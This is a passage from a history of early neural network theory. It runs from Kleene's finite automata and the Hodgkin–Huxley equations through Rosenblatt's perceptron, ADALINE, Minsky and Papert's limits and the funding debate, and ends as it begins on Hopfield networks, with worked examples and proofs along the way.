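In the summer of 1951, while working for RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, Stephen Kleene took up the question of what nets with loops can compute. He published the result more widely in 1956. He had given up on McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops after finding an apparent counterexample to one of their formulas.

Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, defines an event as any property of a net's input up to the present, such as "the input fired three steps ago" or "the input has fired at some time". A net represents an event if one of its neurons fires a fixed time after each occurrence of the event and at no other time.

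Some events depend only on the inputs during a fixed number of recent steps. With two input neurons and three steps there are 2⁶ = 64 possible histories, and each such event is a set of these histories. A net without loops can represent any event of this kind that requires at least one input pulse.

Kleene saw that nets without loops could not adequately explain memory. Suppose something a man experienced at the age of 10 affects what he does at 60. Without loops, the pulse has to travel down a chain of delay neurons for 50 years. At half a millisecond per neuron, Kleene estimated that the chain would need more than a trillion neurons, many times the number in a human brain. The same behaviour at 61 would need a longer chain. He concluded that a theory of memory needed events that can extend indefinitely far into the past.

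He called the events that nets with loops can represent "regular". In the modern definition given by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Regular event*, a regular event is built from single symbols by applying three operations a finite number of times: choosing between two patterns, putting one after another, and repeating a pattern any number of times.

One of Kleene's examples is "the input has fired an odd number of times". Write 1 for a step at which the input fires, 0 for a step at which it doesn't, and ∗ for any number of repetitions, including none. The event is then:

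0∗ 1 0∗ (1 0∗ 1 0∗)∗

This is one pulse with any amount of silence around it, followed by any number of blocks that contain two pulses each. Three neurons with a threshold of 1 are enough to represent it:

- Neuron a is excited by the input and inhibited by a and b.
- Neuron b is excited by a and b and inhibited by the input.
- Neuron P is excited by a and b.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
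|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulses so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P fires when the number of pulses as of two steps earlier was odd. The net stores only which of a and b is active, not the number itself. Each new pulse switches between them, so the net can operate indefinitely without running out of storage.

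Kleene proved that a suitably started net can represent any regular event, and that no net can represent any other kind. He also gave an example of an event that no net can represent: the input has fired at every step so far whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9 and so on), and at no other step. Suppose the input follows this pattern for a long time and then stops after one of the squares. The event remains true until the next square, when a pulse is missing. But a net has finitely many states, so without new input it must eventually repeat a state and enter a cycle. Because the gaps between squares keep growing, a late enough gap leaves the net already repeating its cycle when the next pulse is due, and it cannot register that the pulse is missing.

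Kleene proved this limit for any device made of a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of states, so it doesn't depend on the parts being nerve cells. He called such devices finite automata. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, list nerve nets among the first of many equivalent definitions. They thought that finiteness brought the theory closer to a physical machine than Turing's unlimited tape did. Programmers now search text with "regular expressions", a notation descended from Kleene's.

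Kleene left open how closely the model fits real nerve nets, and thought it implausible that any version fits exactly. He also thought it biologically implausible that an organism would rely on the firing of a single neuron to carry important information, although his theory represents every event that way.

### Von Neumann's doubts

Von Neumann had taken more from the 1943 paper than anyone else, but within eighteen months of the EDVAC report he doubted that the paper's approach was a good way to study the brain. In November 1946 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician then founding cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Von Neumann thought that he, Wiener and Pitts had made a mistake by starting with the human nervous system, perhaps the most complicated object they could have chosen.

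Von Neumann's main objection was that the theory was too powerful. McCulloch, Pitts and Turing had shown in "absolute and hopeless generality" that a suitable neural mechanism can carry out any definite procedure. Observing what an organism does therefore reveals almost nothing about its mechanism, since some net could produce whatever behaviour was observed. Only work on the cells themselves could help. He suggested studying something much simpler, such as a virus.

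McCulloch and Pitts had treated the same generality as a defence against errors in their physiology. Von Neumann saw it as a weakness, because physiologists cannot use a theory that fits any finding to decide where to look.

Von Neumann returned to the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1957. A digital computer of his day worked with numbers of ten or twelve decimal digits, because small errors accumulate over the steps of a long calculation. The nervous system seemed to him to carry quantities mainly as firing rates, which are precise to only two or three digits. No computer could do long calculations reliably at that precision. Since brains work despite it, he inferred that they must use shorter chains of steps and some kind of statistical coding, and that the brain's internal "language" is probably quite unlike the logic and mathematics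 that people write down.

The estimate of precision was rough, but his argument challenges the assumption that mattered most to McCulloch, that a single pulse is a true or false proposition. If the pulse rate carries the message, adding or removing one pulse hardly changes it.

### A threshold that moves

Neurophysiologists disregarded the theory without any prompting from von Neumann. Jerome Lettvin, who later worked with McCulloch and Pitts, wrote that "the whole field of neurology and neurobiology ignored" its structure, message and form, and that it instead inspired the future enthusiasts of artificial intelligence. Lettvin was a friend writing decades later, and Piccinini finds that he made clear errors elsewhere. For example, Lettvin stated that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew Turing's paper in 1943, but their own paper refers to Turing machines. Piccinini nevertheless agrees with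 him on this point. The theory offered no testable predictions and was far removed from what physiologists could do in a laboratory. McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their own later experiments either.

Physiologists were meanwhile finding out what a threshold is. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical account of the spike in the giant axon of the squid, which is thick enough to take an electrode inside. They used a method called the voltage clamp. An electronic feedback circuit holds the voltage across the membrane at a value the experimenter chooses, and the current needed to hold it there reveals how much charge is crossing the membrane. By replacing most of the sodium in the surrounding fluid, they could separate the current carried by sodium from the current carried by potassium. They fitted equations to each and put them together:

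C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that the experimenter or a neighbouring piece of axon supplies. The three terms after I are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current reverses. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and change at rates that depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly and lets sodium in. h and n change more slowly, with h falling to shut the sodium off and n increasing to let potassium out.

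A spike follows from these rates. A small rise in voltage raises m, so sodium enters and pushes the voltage up further, which raises m again. If this inflow exceeds the outward currents, the voltage rises sharply until h and n bring it back down. Otherwise, the disturbance dies away.

The stimulation the axon needs to fire depends on the current values of h and n, and so on its recent history, rather than on a constant threshold in the equation. Just after a spike, h is low and n is high, so the axon cannot fire again. A current that increases slowly enough may never trigger a spike, because h and n have time to adjust. The equations also reproduce a known effect that no McCulloch–Pitts neuron can show. If a current holds the voltage below rest for a while, h rises and n falls, and when the current stops the axon may fire without any excitation.

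Hodgkin and Huxley then tested the equations in a way that the logical theory did not allow. They calculated the speed of a spike along the axon, which they had not used to fit the equations. The calculation gave 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2.

Hodgkin and Huxley kept the all-or-none spike, but it followed from their equations instead of being assumed. They used differential equations, as Rashevsky's group had before McCulloch arrived, but had measured the values that went into the equations. According to Piccinini, many mathematically inclined neuroscientists also returned to differential equations after 1943 and added tools from physics, control theory, statistics and information theory.

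### The frog's eye

McCulloch and Pitts took part in one of the experiments that moved the field further from their theory. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. Physiologists had usually tested the eye with spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues instead placed the frog inside a metal hemisphere and moved objects around the hemisphere's inner surface with magnets held outside. The frog saw edges, dark discs and a colour photograph of its habitat.

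They found four main groups of fibres, and none of them simply reported how bright a point was:

| Fibres respond to | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | Fire when a sharp edge enters their area, and continue while it stays there |
| Small convex shapes | Fire for a small dark object that moves into their area |
| Moving edges | Fire for any distinct edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming | Fire when the light falls |

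The fibres that respond to small convex shapes attracted the most attention. They fired when an object the size of a fly moved across the photograph of the habitat, but not when the whole photograph moved, with or without the object fixed to it. Lettvin and colleagues asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. They concluded that the eye speaks to the brain "in a language already highly organized and interpreted".

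This partly fits the logical theory. A fibre that fires for a small moving object looks like a neuron that "proposes" its stimulus, or one that represents an event in Kleene's sense. But the fibres responded with bursts of varying length and frequency, and whether they fired depended on relations across a patch of the retina. In 1969 Frank Werblin and John Dowling recorded from inside retinal cells and showed that most of the cells before the optic nerve don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so much of the selecting happens before there are any all-or-none pulses for logic to describe.

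Lettvin recalled that the frog results disappointed Pitts, who saw that logic did not play the central part he had expected. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published their first recordings from the cat's visual cortex in the same year, and those recordings influenced artificial networks far more.

### How much one neuron does

Hodgkin and Huxley described a length of axon. The logical neuron also simply adds its inputs together wherever they arrive. This turned out to be wrong for many real neurons, whose dendrites can amplify signals or produce spikes of their own.

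Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy and tumours. They injected currents of different strengths through fine electrodes on the dendrites of individual cells. They found calcium spikes in the dendrites that were largest when the current just reached the threshold and became smaller as the current increased. In a McCulloch–Pitts neuron, more excitation can never reduce the output.

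A branch like this can compute XOR, which no single threshold unit can. Either of two inputs alone triggers a strong dendritic spike, but both together are too strong and produce a weak one. Gidon and colleagues showed this in a computer model of the cell. They measured the unusual spikes in living tissue but did not observe a neuron computing XOR on two natural inputs, and nobody yet knows whether the brain uses this ability.

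Three threshold units can also compute XOR, so McCulloch and Pitts could have answered, as they did to other objections, that an equivalent net exists. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) tried to measure how large a net equivalent to a single neuron has to be. They took a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from the rat's cortex, sent random spikes to its 1,278 simulated synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict these accurately, and one that succeeded had seven layers of 128 units each.

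They then removed NMDA receptors, a type of synaptic channel, from the simulation. These receptors pass more current when the nearby membrane is already excited, so neighbouring inputs on a branch reinforce each other. Without them, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The depth therefore came mostly from interactions within the dendrites, which the artificial unit leaves out.

The experiment showed how deep a certain kind of network had to be to match a simulated neuron. It did not find the simplest description of the cell, so "one neuron equals a seven-layer network" is still a bad summary. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, where the deep network had millions. Their model has slowly decaying internal variables, so it doesn't need extra layers to reconstruct the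 recent past. Even so, 10,000 parameters is far more than one weight for each of 1,278 synapses and a bias.

In the December 2024 preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues used the method to compare species. They scored each simulated cell by how poorly an artificial network of fixed size could imitate it. Human pyramidal cells scored as considerably more complex than those of rats, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors. The score depends on the network chosen for the imitation, so it is better suited to ranking cells than to estimating how many artificial units are equivalent to one neuron.

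### Was the argument circular?

Researchers who say that a dendrite "computes XOR" are using the vocabulary of the 1943 McCulloch–Pitts model to describe a cell that breaks the model's rules. Piccinini sees an irony in how that vocabulary became established, and his point amounts to a charge of circularity. If people took a model built to suit logic as evidence that the brain computes, they had already assumed their conclusion.

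The charge is fair against McCulloch. At a symposium in 1948 he said that he and Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine", which is a choice of method. A few sentences later, he said that the simplest suitable assumptions are enough to show that a nervous system can compute any computable number. At most, this follows for a net with a tape. It follows for a nervous system only if the nervous system resembles the net in the relevant ways, which was the point in dispute.

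It is less clear how many others made the mistake. Kleene avoided it by stating that the fit to real nerves was an open question. Von Neumann saw in 1946 that such a general result reveals little about the brain in particular, although Piccinini finds remarks elsewhere in his work that come closer to the error. Piccinini also points to an argument common in later decades, based on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Some writers inferred that the brain itself must be computational. This does not follow, because the thesis concerns procedures that people carry out with pencil and paper, not the workings of their brain cells. But it is a different mistake from citing the 1943 nets as evidence. Piccinini says that philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett read the thesis as a claim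 about psychology, but he does not show in each case that they relied on McCulloch and Pitts.

The original argument was not wholly circular either. Physiologists had established the all-or-none spike by experiment, which gives some independent reason to think that neurons send discrete signals. But to get from discrete signals to a digital computer, McCulloch and Pitts also had to assume equal time steps, a fixed threshold and parts that never fail. These assumptions had the least support, and Hodgkin and Huxley's work removed what little support there was for the fixed threshold.

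*The Computational Theory of Cognition*, a later essay on the same history, criticises the unwarranted confidence that nervous systems are digital computers, but maintains the weaker claim that neural activity is a kind of computation. On this view, neural mechanisms have the function of manipulating variables according to rules, and those variables could in principle exist in some other physical medium. A neuron with a moving threshold and active dendrites can satisfy that definition as well as a logical neuron can. The essay leaves open whether neural computation is digital, analogue or of a kind of its own, so its claim does not by itself give a reason to model the brain with threshold units.

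## The perceptron and its limits, 1957–1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, kept McCulloch and Pitts's threshold unit but connected the units largely at random and let training determine what they computed, rather than designing a net for each task. He called these networks perceptrons. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work from July 1957.

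### Probability in place of logic

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) complained that symbolic logic and digital computers had led theorists to build brain models that merely carried out particular algorithms. Such models needed exact wiring and synchronised firing, and he thought no refinement would make them explain biological intelligence.

Rosenblatt had begun with a question about memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found that when he removed parts of a rat's cortex, the rat's memory of a maze depended more on how much he removed than on which part. This suggested that a memory is spread over many cells. In a logical net, by contrast, one wrong connection could stop the whole net from working.

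Rosenblatt also assumed that genes fix only the rough layout of the brain, so no two animals have the same wiring. Logic can describe one circuit whose every connection is known, but he needed to describe all the networks that share certain statistical features, such as the average number of connections per cell, so he used probability theory.

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) called the older approach "monotypic" and his own "genotypic". He thought that building a monotypic net only confirms that a solution exists, an objection that resembles von Neumann's complaint of 1946.

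The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had objected that if chance determines each individual's circuits, nobody can ever predict behaviour in detail from a detailed model of them. Rosenblatt replied that physicists derive reliable laws for a gas without tracking its molecules. The reply works for behaviour that depends on averages over many cells, but some behaviour may depend on precise inherited wiring. Rosenblatt knew of evidence for such wiring, including Lettvin's work, and left open how much of the brain is wired this way.

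### Hebb's rule

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them becomes stronger. In modern notation, the change in the weight is:

Δw = η x y

Here x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell, and η is a small positive number that sets how much the weight changes. The weight rises when both cells are active and stays the same when either is silent. Hebb thought that cells which often fire together become linked into "cell assemblies", and that the activity of an assembly corresponds to a simple idea or percept. His rule was a conjecture about synapses, and he had not recorded such changes.

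Rosenblatt took from Hebb, and from a psychology book by the economist Friedrich Hayek, the view that a brain stores what it learns as changed connections and keeps no picture of the stimulus. He called this the "connectionist" position. But he thought Hebb's theory was too loose to test. A group led by Nathaniel Rochester had simulated cell assemblies on an IBM computer, but had to invent so many details the theory left out that Rosenblatt thought the inconclusive results were a poor test of Hebb's theory.

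Rosenblatt's learning rule of 1958 was still close to Hebb's. Each association cell had a "value", which measured how strongly its impulses affected the cells it reached. The experimenter showed the perceptron a picture and forced it to give the desired response. The active cells connected to that response then gained value, whether or not the perceptron would have answered correctly by itself.

This caused trouble when the classes were unequal. If a perceptron was shown many more squares than circles, the cells for "square" kept gaining value and could outweigh those for "circle" even when the picture was a circle. Rosenblatt tried a version in which active cells gained value at the expense of inactive ones, and another in which the experimenter could also reduce values as a punishment.

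### "First and foremost a brain model"

By 1962 engineers were treating the perceptron as a device for recognising patterns. Rosenblatt objected that it was "first and foremost a brain model" and that its purpose was to find the physical conditions under which psychological abilities appear, though inventors were free to use his results. He also disliked people speaking of "Perceptron" as if it were one machine. When they asked how it was performing, he was tempted to ask how Neutron and Electron were behaving.

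In his 1958 paper, Rosenblatt claimed to predict learning curves from six quantities that could in principle be measured in a nervous system: the numbers of excitatory and inhibitory connections to each association cell, its threshold, the share of response cells it reaches, and the numbers of association and response cells. He called this the first completed bridge between biophysics and psychology. However, he tested his equations by simulating perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer. The simulations showed that the equations described perceptrons, but he reported no animal measurements to show that they described brains, and the "value" of a cell was a quantity he had postulated.

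Rosenblatt knew he was simplifying. In his 1962 book, he reviewed evidence that signals spread and fade across a neuron's dendrites and that some patches of membrane are more sensitive than others. He kept the fixed threshold because it made the model possible to analyse. McCulloch and Pitts had simplified for much the same reason.

### The units and the Mark I

A basic perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units form an artificial retina, and each is on when light falls on it. Association units each receive fixed connections from several sensory units chosen at random, and fire when their total input reaches a threshold. Response units receive adjustable connections from the association units and produce the output.

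Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes association units that each have two excitatory connections, one inhibitory connection and a threshold of 2. A unit fires only if light falls on both of its excitatory points and not on its inhibitory one, so it detects a small, arbitrary feature of the picture. In a large collection of these units, the set that fires describes the picture.

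Rosenblatt worked out when such a system can recognise pictures it has never seen. Suppose it has 1,000 association units and each picture activates 100 of them. Two unrelated pictures will share about 10 active units by chance. If two squares typically share 30, while a square and a circle share only 5, training on one square strengthens 30 of the units that a second square activates but only 5 of those that a circle activates. The perceptron can therefore generalise when the overlap is above chance within a class and below chance between classes. When Rosenblatt arbitrarily assigned pictures of random dots to classes, its answers to new pictures were no better than guessing.

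The theory also produced the result he had wanted about memory. Because many association units contribute to each response, removing some of them slightly weakens all the learned responses rather than erasing any one.

The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team built at the end of the 1950s, had a retina of 400 light-sensitive cells, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each association unit could receive up to 40 connections from the retina. The adjustable weights were potentiometers (variable resistors), which small electric motors turned during training. The machine filled a room, and Rosenblatt considered the motors intolerable for anything much larger.

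### Learning from mistakes

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule that changes the weights only when the answer is wrong. Let t be the desired output of a threshold unit and y its actual output, each 0 or 1. After each example:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ

b ← b + η(t − y)

The perceptron rule raises the weights of a unit's active inputs if the unit should have fired but didn't, and lowers them if it fired but shouldn't have. Unlike Hebb's rule, which has no term for the desired output, the perceptron rule needs a teacher to supply it.

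To train a unit on OR, start with both weights and the bias at 0, set η to 1, and go through the four examples in order. As before, the unit outputs 1 if its total is zero or more. It makes five mistakes:

| Pass | Input | Total | Output | Desired | New w₁, w₂, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, −1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
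| 2 | 0, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 |

The fourth pass has no mistakes, so the weights stay at 1 and 1 and the bias at −1.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guarantees that training will end like this if some setting of the adjustable weights gives the right answer for every example and each example keeps coming back. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said he did not believe the claim at first and later admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

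A modern version of the proof takes only a few lines. Treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. For each example, let z be the list of inputs, with every sign reversed if the desired output is 0. With η = 1, the learning rule adds z to the list of weights w after each mistake. Let w·z be the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. A mistake can happen only when w·z ≤ 0.

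Let R be the length of the longest z. Assume the data are separable, so that some list of weights u, of length 1, gives u·z ≥ γ for every example, where γ is positive. γ is the margin by which u correctly classifies the hardest example. Start with w = 0 and suppose the unit has made k mistakes.

1. Each mistake raises u·w by at least γ, so u·w ≥ kγ.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w from |w|² to |w|² + 2w·z + |z|². The middle term is zero or negative, so the squared length grows by at most R². After k mistakes, |w| ≤ R√k.
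3. Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed |w|. Therefore kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

For OR, R² is 3 and the best possible γ is 1/3, so the bound is 27 mistakes, well above the five in the table.

The theorem applies only when a solution exists, and it doesn't guarantee correct answers on new examples. Its proof is purely geometric and uses no property of nerve cells. The brain analogy guided Rosenblatt, who was looking for a network that could acquire its abilities as he believed a brain does. It is harder to say that biology supplied a component, because the adjustable connections a perceptron needs to learn came from a theory about brains that was still unconfirmed in 1958.

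### Headlines and demonstrations

In July 1958, the Office of Naval Research presented the project to the press in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected its machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The *New Yorker* called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

The reporters saw a simulation on an IBM 704 that was trained to classify squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field. After training, it was correct in 97 of 100 trials. A single threshold unit can do this if it has positive weights from one half of the field and negative weights from the other. As Olazaran points out, the program classified pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina and had not learned to recognise a square. It would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared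 on either side at random.

Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had contributed to the excitement. According to the *New York Times*, he predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was only one difficult step further. He was more careful in his own paper, which the journal had received in April. There he reported that perceptrons had great difficulty with relations, as in "name the object left of the square", and that a system "more advanced in principle" seemed necessary for abstract thought.

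The brain analogy helped to sustain funding. Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant, told Olazaran that a government agency needs publicity to keep public support. The analogy also led people to expect a conscious machine. That expectation rested almost entirely on the supposed likeness to a brain, since a program that could tell left from right gave no reason for it.

### ADALINE

Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff published a different learning rule in 1960. Their unit, ADALINE, was short for "adaptive linear neuron". It also forms a weighted total s and applies a threshold to it, but the learning rule compares the desired output with s, before the threshold:

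wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − s)xᵢ

If the error on an example is ½(t − s)², its slope with respect to wᵢ is −(t − s)xᵢ, so the rule changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the steps are small, the weights approach, over many examples, the values that minimize the average squared error, which is why the method is called least mean squares, or LMS.

If the desired output is 1, the total is 0.3 and η is 0.1, the perceptron rule changes nothing because the output is already 1, while the LMS rule adds 0.07 to the weight of every input that equals 1. The LMS rule also settles near a best compromise when no weights classify every example correctly, whereas the perceptron rule never stops correcting them. But the weights with the smallest squared error can misclassify an example that the perceptron rule would eventually get right.

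Widrow saw no value in Rosenblatt's random wiring because he thought random connections broke up whatever structure a picture had. He told Olazaran that he once took an ADALINE the size of a small suitcase to Cornell and had it do a small problem that gave the Mark I great difficulty. This is only his recollection of a single problem, but a group at the Stanford Research Institute also did without random wiring in its machine, Minos. Its designers took their ideas for processing images from the new recordings of the frog's optic nerve and the cat's visual cortex. Random wiring is the clearest example of a feature Rosenblatt took from neuroanatomy and built into a machine, and nobody showed that it improved the machine.

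The LMS rule was most successful outside neural networks. Widrow's group applied it to adaptive filters, including filters for antennas and telephone systems. On a telephone line, for example, part of a caller's voice can return as an echo. A filter estimates the echo as a weighted sum of the most recent samples of the outgoing voice. The equipment subtracts this estimate from the returning signal and treats what is left as the error, t − s. The rule then uses the error to adjust the weights, and keeps adjusting them if the line changes.

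Such a filter lacks a threshold, the one feature of the unit that stood for a spike. Calculus and statistics explain why it works, and an engineer can check that it does by listening to the line. At most, the brain analogy guided Widrow and Hoff's early search, since they began with a "neuron" that classified patterns. When neural networks became unpopular, the group announced that ADALINE stood for "adaptive linear element", a change of name that did not affect how it worked.

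### What one layer of learning cannot do

XOR defeats both the perceptron rule and LMS when there is only one unit to train. For a threshold unit to compute it, the weights and bias would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Input 0, 0 must give 0: b < 0
- Input 1, 0 must give 1: w₁ + b ≥ 0
- Input 0, 1 must give 1: w₂ + b ≥ 0
- Input 1, 1 must give 0: w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, which contradicts the fourth condition.

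Rosenblatt's perceptrons could still compute XOR, because they also had association units. If one association unit copies each input and a third computes their AND, a response unit with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −1 gives the right answer in all four cases. The limits of these perceptrons depend on how much of the retina an association unit must take input from.

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had studied learning with Jean Piaget in Geneva, spent several years on that question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) analysed parity, the question of whether an odd number of points is lit. XOR is parity for two points. They proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights can compute parity over n points only if at least one association unit is connected to all n. Roughly, the proof starts by supposing that no association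 unit is connected to more than k points.

1. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so the perceptron must still be right after any rearrangement of the points. Average the response unit's total over all rearrangements. The average is still zero or more for odd pictures and below zero for even ones.
2. This average depends only on m, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. For instance, a unit that fires when two particular points are both lit will fire in a fraction m(m − 1)/n(n − 1) of the rearrangements, which has degree 2. Any unit that sees k points is a weighted sum of terms like this one, each involving k points or fewer.
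3. As m goes from 0 to n, the average has to switch between negative and non-negative n times. A polynomial needs a degree of at least n to do that, so k must be at least n.

The Mark I's retina had 400 points, and each association unit had at most 40 connections, so no training could have taught the machine parity, that is, whether the number of active points on the whole retina was odd or even. Kleene's three-neuron net with loops can solve the same problem if the points arrive one at a time. The theorem limits networks that receive the whole picture at once and have one layer of adjustable weights, whatever their units are made of.

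Minsky and Papert also proved that such a perceptron cannot decide whether a figure is all in one piece unless its association units take input from more and more points as the retina grows. Rosenblatt had acknowledged similar difficulties in 1962, when he listed separating a figure from its background and recognizing spatial relations among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

Minsky and Papert had no such proofs about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", said that testing this judgement was an important problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that they had treated a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure. He was right that the theorems did not cover more complex perceptrons, but he could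 not show that anyone knew how to train them well. Rosenblatt's 1962 book has a section on "back-propagating" error corrections, but he still counted an efficient way to train the earlier layers among the unsolved problems. A widely used training method came only in the 1980s.

### The book and the money

The dates don't fit well with the common account, repeated by the Open University, that *Perceptrons* (1969) ended the generous funding of such machines. According to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, the main projects were in crisis by about 1965. The Stanford Research Institute group moved from neural networks to robotics when its Army money ran out in 1966. Widrow had turned to adaptive filters, and thought most of Minsky and Papert's proofs were irrelevant to the machines he had been building. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said that Rosenblatt had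 failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) examines the "official" history, according to which Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this account prevailed because of the rise of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Supporters of symbolic AI were gaining institutions, money and authority, and the official account justified their position.

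Minsky gave differing accounts of whether *Perceptrons* ended research on perceptrons. In 1981 he told a journalist that thousands of papers on them had appeared up to 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He later told Olazaran that neural network researchers were already worried by 1965, because their machines were very limited and they wanted money for bigger ones. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that some hostility lay behind the book and that he and Minsky had thought the field was wasting funds. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, he compared the standard history, in which he has a leading part, to a fairy tale.

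Funding also declined for other reasons. Growth in American research funding slowed from about 1965, and military agencies increasingly wanted practical results. Denicoff recalled that his office could offer around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, but Rosenblatt never won the agency's support. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a restriction in the 1970 defence budget requiring military research to have direct military relevance. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research also supported Minsky's early work, according to Communications of the ACM, so the armed forces did not simply prefer one side from the start.

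The book can't have caused a decline that began years earlier. Its arguments may have contributed, because Minsky had been making some of them in print and at conferences since around 1960, and the people Olazaran interviewed confirmed that they had an effect. But this evidence consists largely of memories from more than twenty years later, and it doesn't show how many grants were lost because of the arguments. Olazaran's account is more convincing about the years after 1969, when many researchers treated theorems about one layer of learning as a judgement on neural networks in general. The theorems were never in doubt, but the conclusion about deeper networks depended on the "intuitive judgement", which the success of symbolic AI made easy to accept.

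## Hopfield networks and backpropagation, 1982 onwards

In the perceptrons that Minsky and Papert analysed, signals travelled one way, from the retina to the response. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology and Bell Laboratories, described a network of threshold units in which signals also travel back. He wanted a memory that recovers a whole item from a fragment, as a reader might recall a full reference from one author's surname and a year.

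### A memory that settles

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) began with an example from mechanics. A particle sliding with friction in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest at the bottom of one of them. If each valley bottom represents a stored item, a starting point on the slope above it represents partial knowledge of that item, and sliding to the bottom retrieves the rest. Any physical system with many stable states could therefore serve as a memory, as long as someone can choose what those states are.

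His units have two states, like McCulloch and Pitts's neurons. The arithmetic is shorter if the states are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, a variant Hopfield also discusses. Let sᵢ be the state of unit i and Tᵢⱼ the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The units update one at a time, in random order:

sᵢ = +1 if Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ > 0, and sᵢ = −1 if Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ < 0

To store a pattern p, set Tᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ for every pair of different units. For several patterns, add up these products. The weight between two units is positive if they usually agree in the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. Hopfield took this prescription from earlier work on associative memory and linked it to Hebb's rule. He assumed that experience or inheritance had already set the weights. The energy of the network is:

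E = −½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Tᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The factor ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. Each pair lowers the energy by the size of its weight if its states fit that weight, and raises it by the same amount if they conflict with it.

Take four units and store the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1. The weight is +1 between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs. Now flip unit 4:

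| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −6 |
| With unit 4 flipped | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Input each unit now receives | +1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | |
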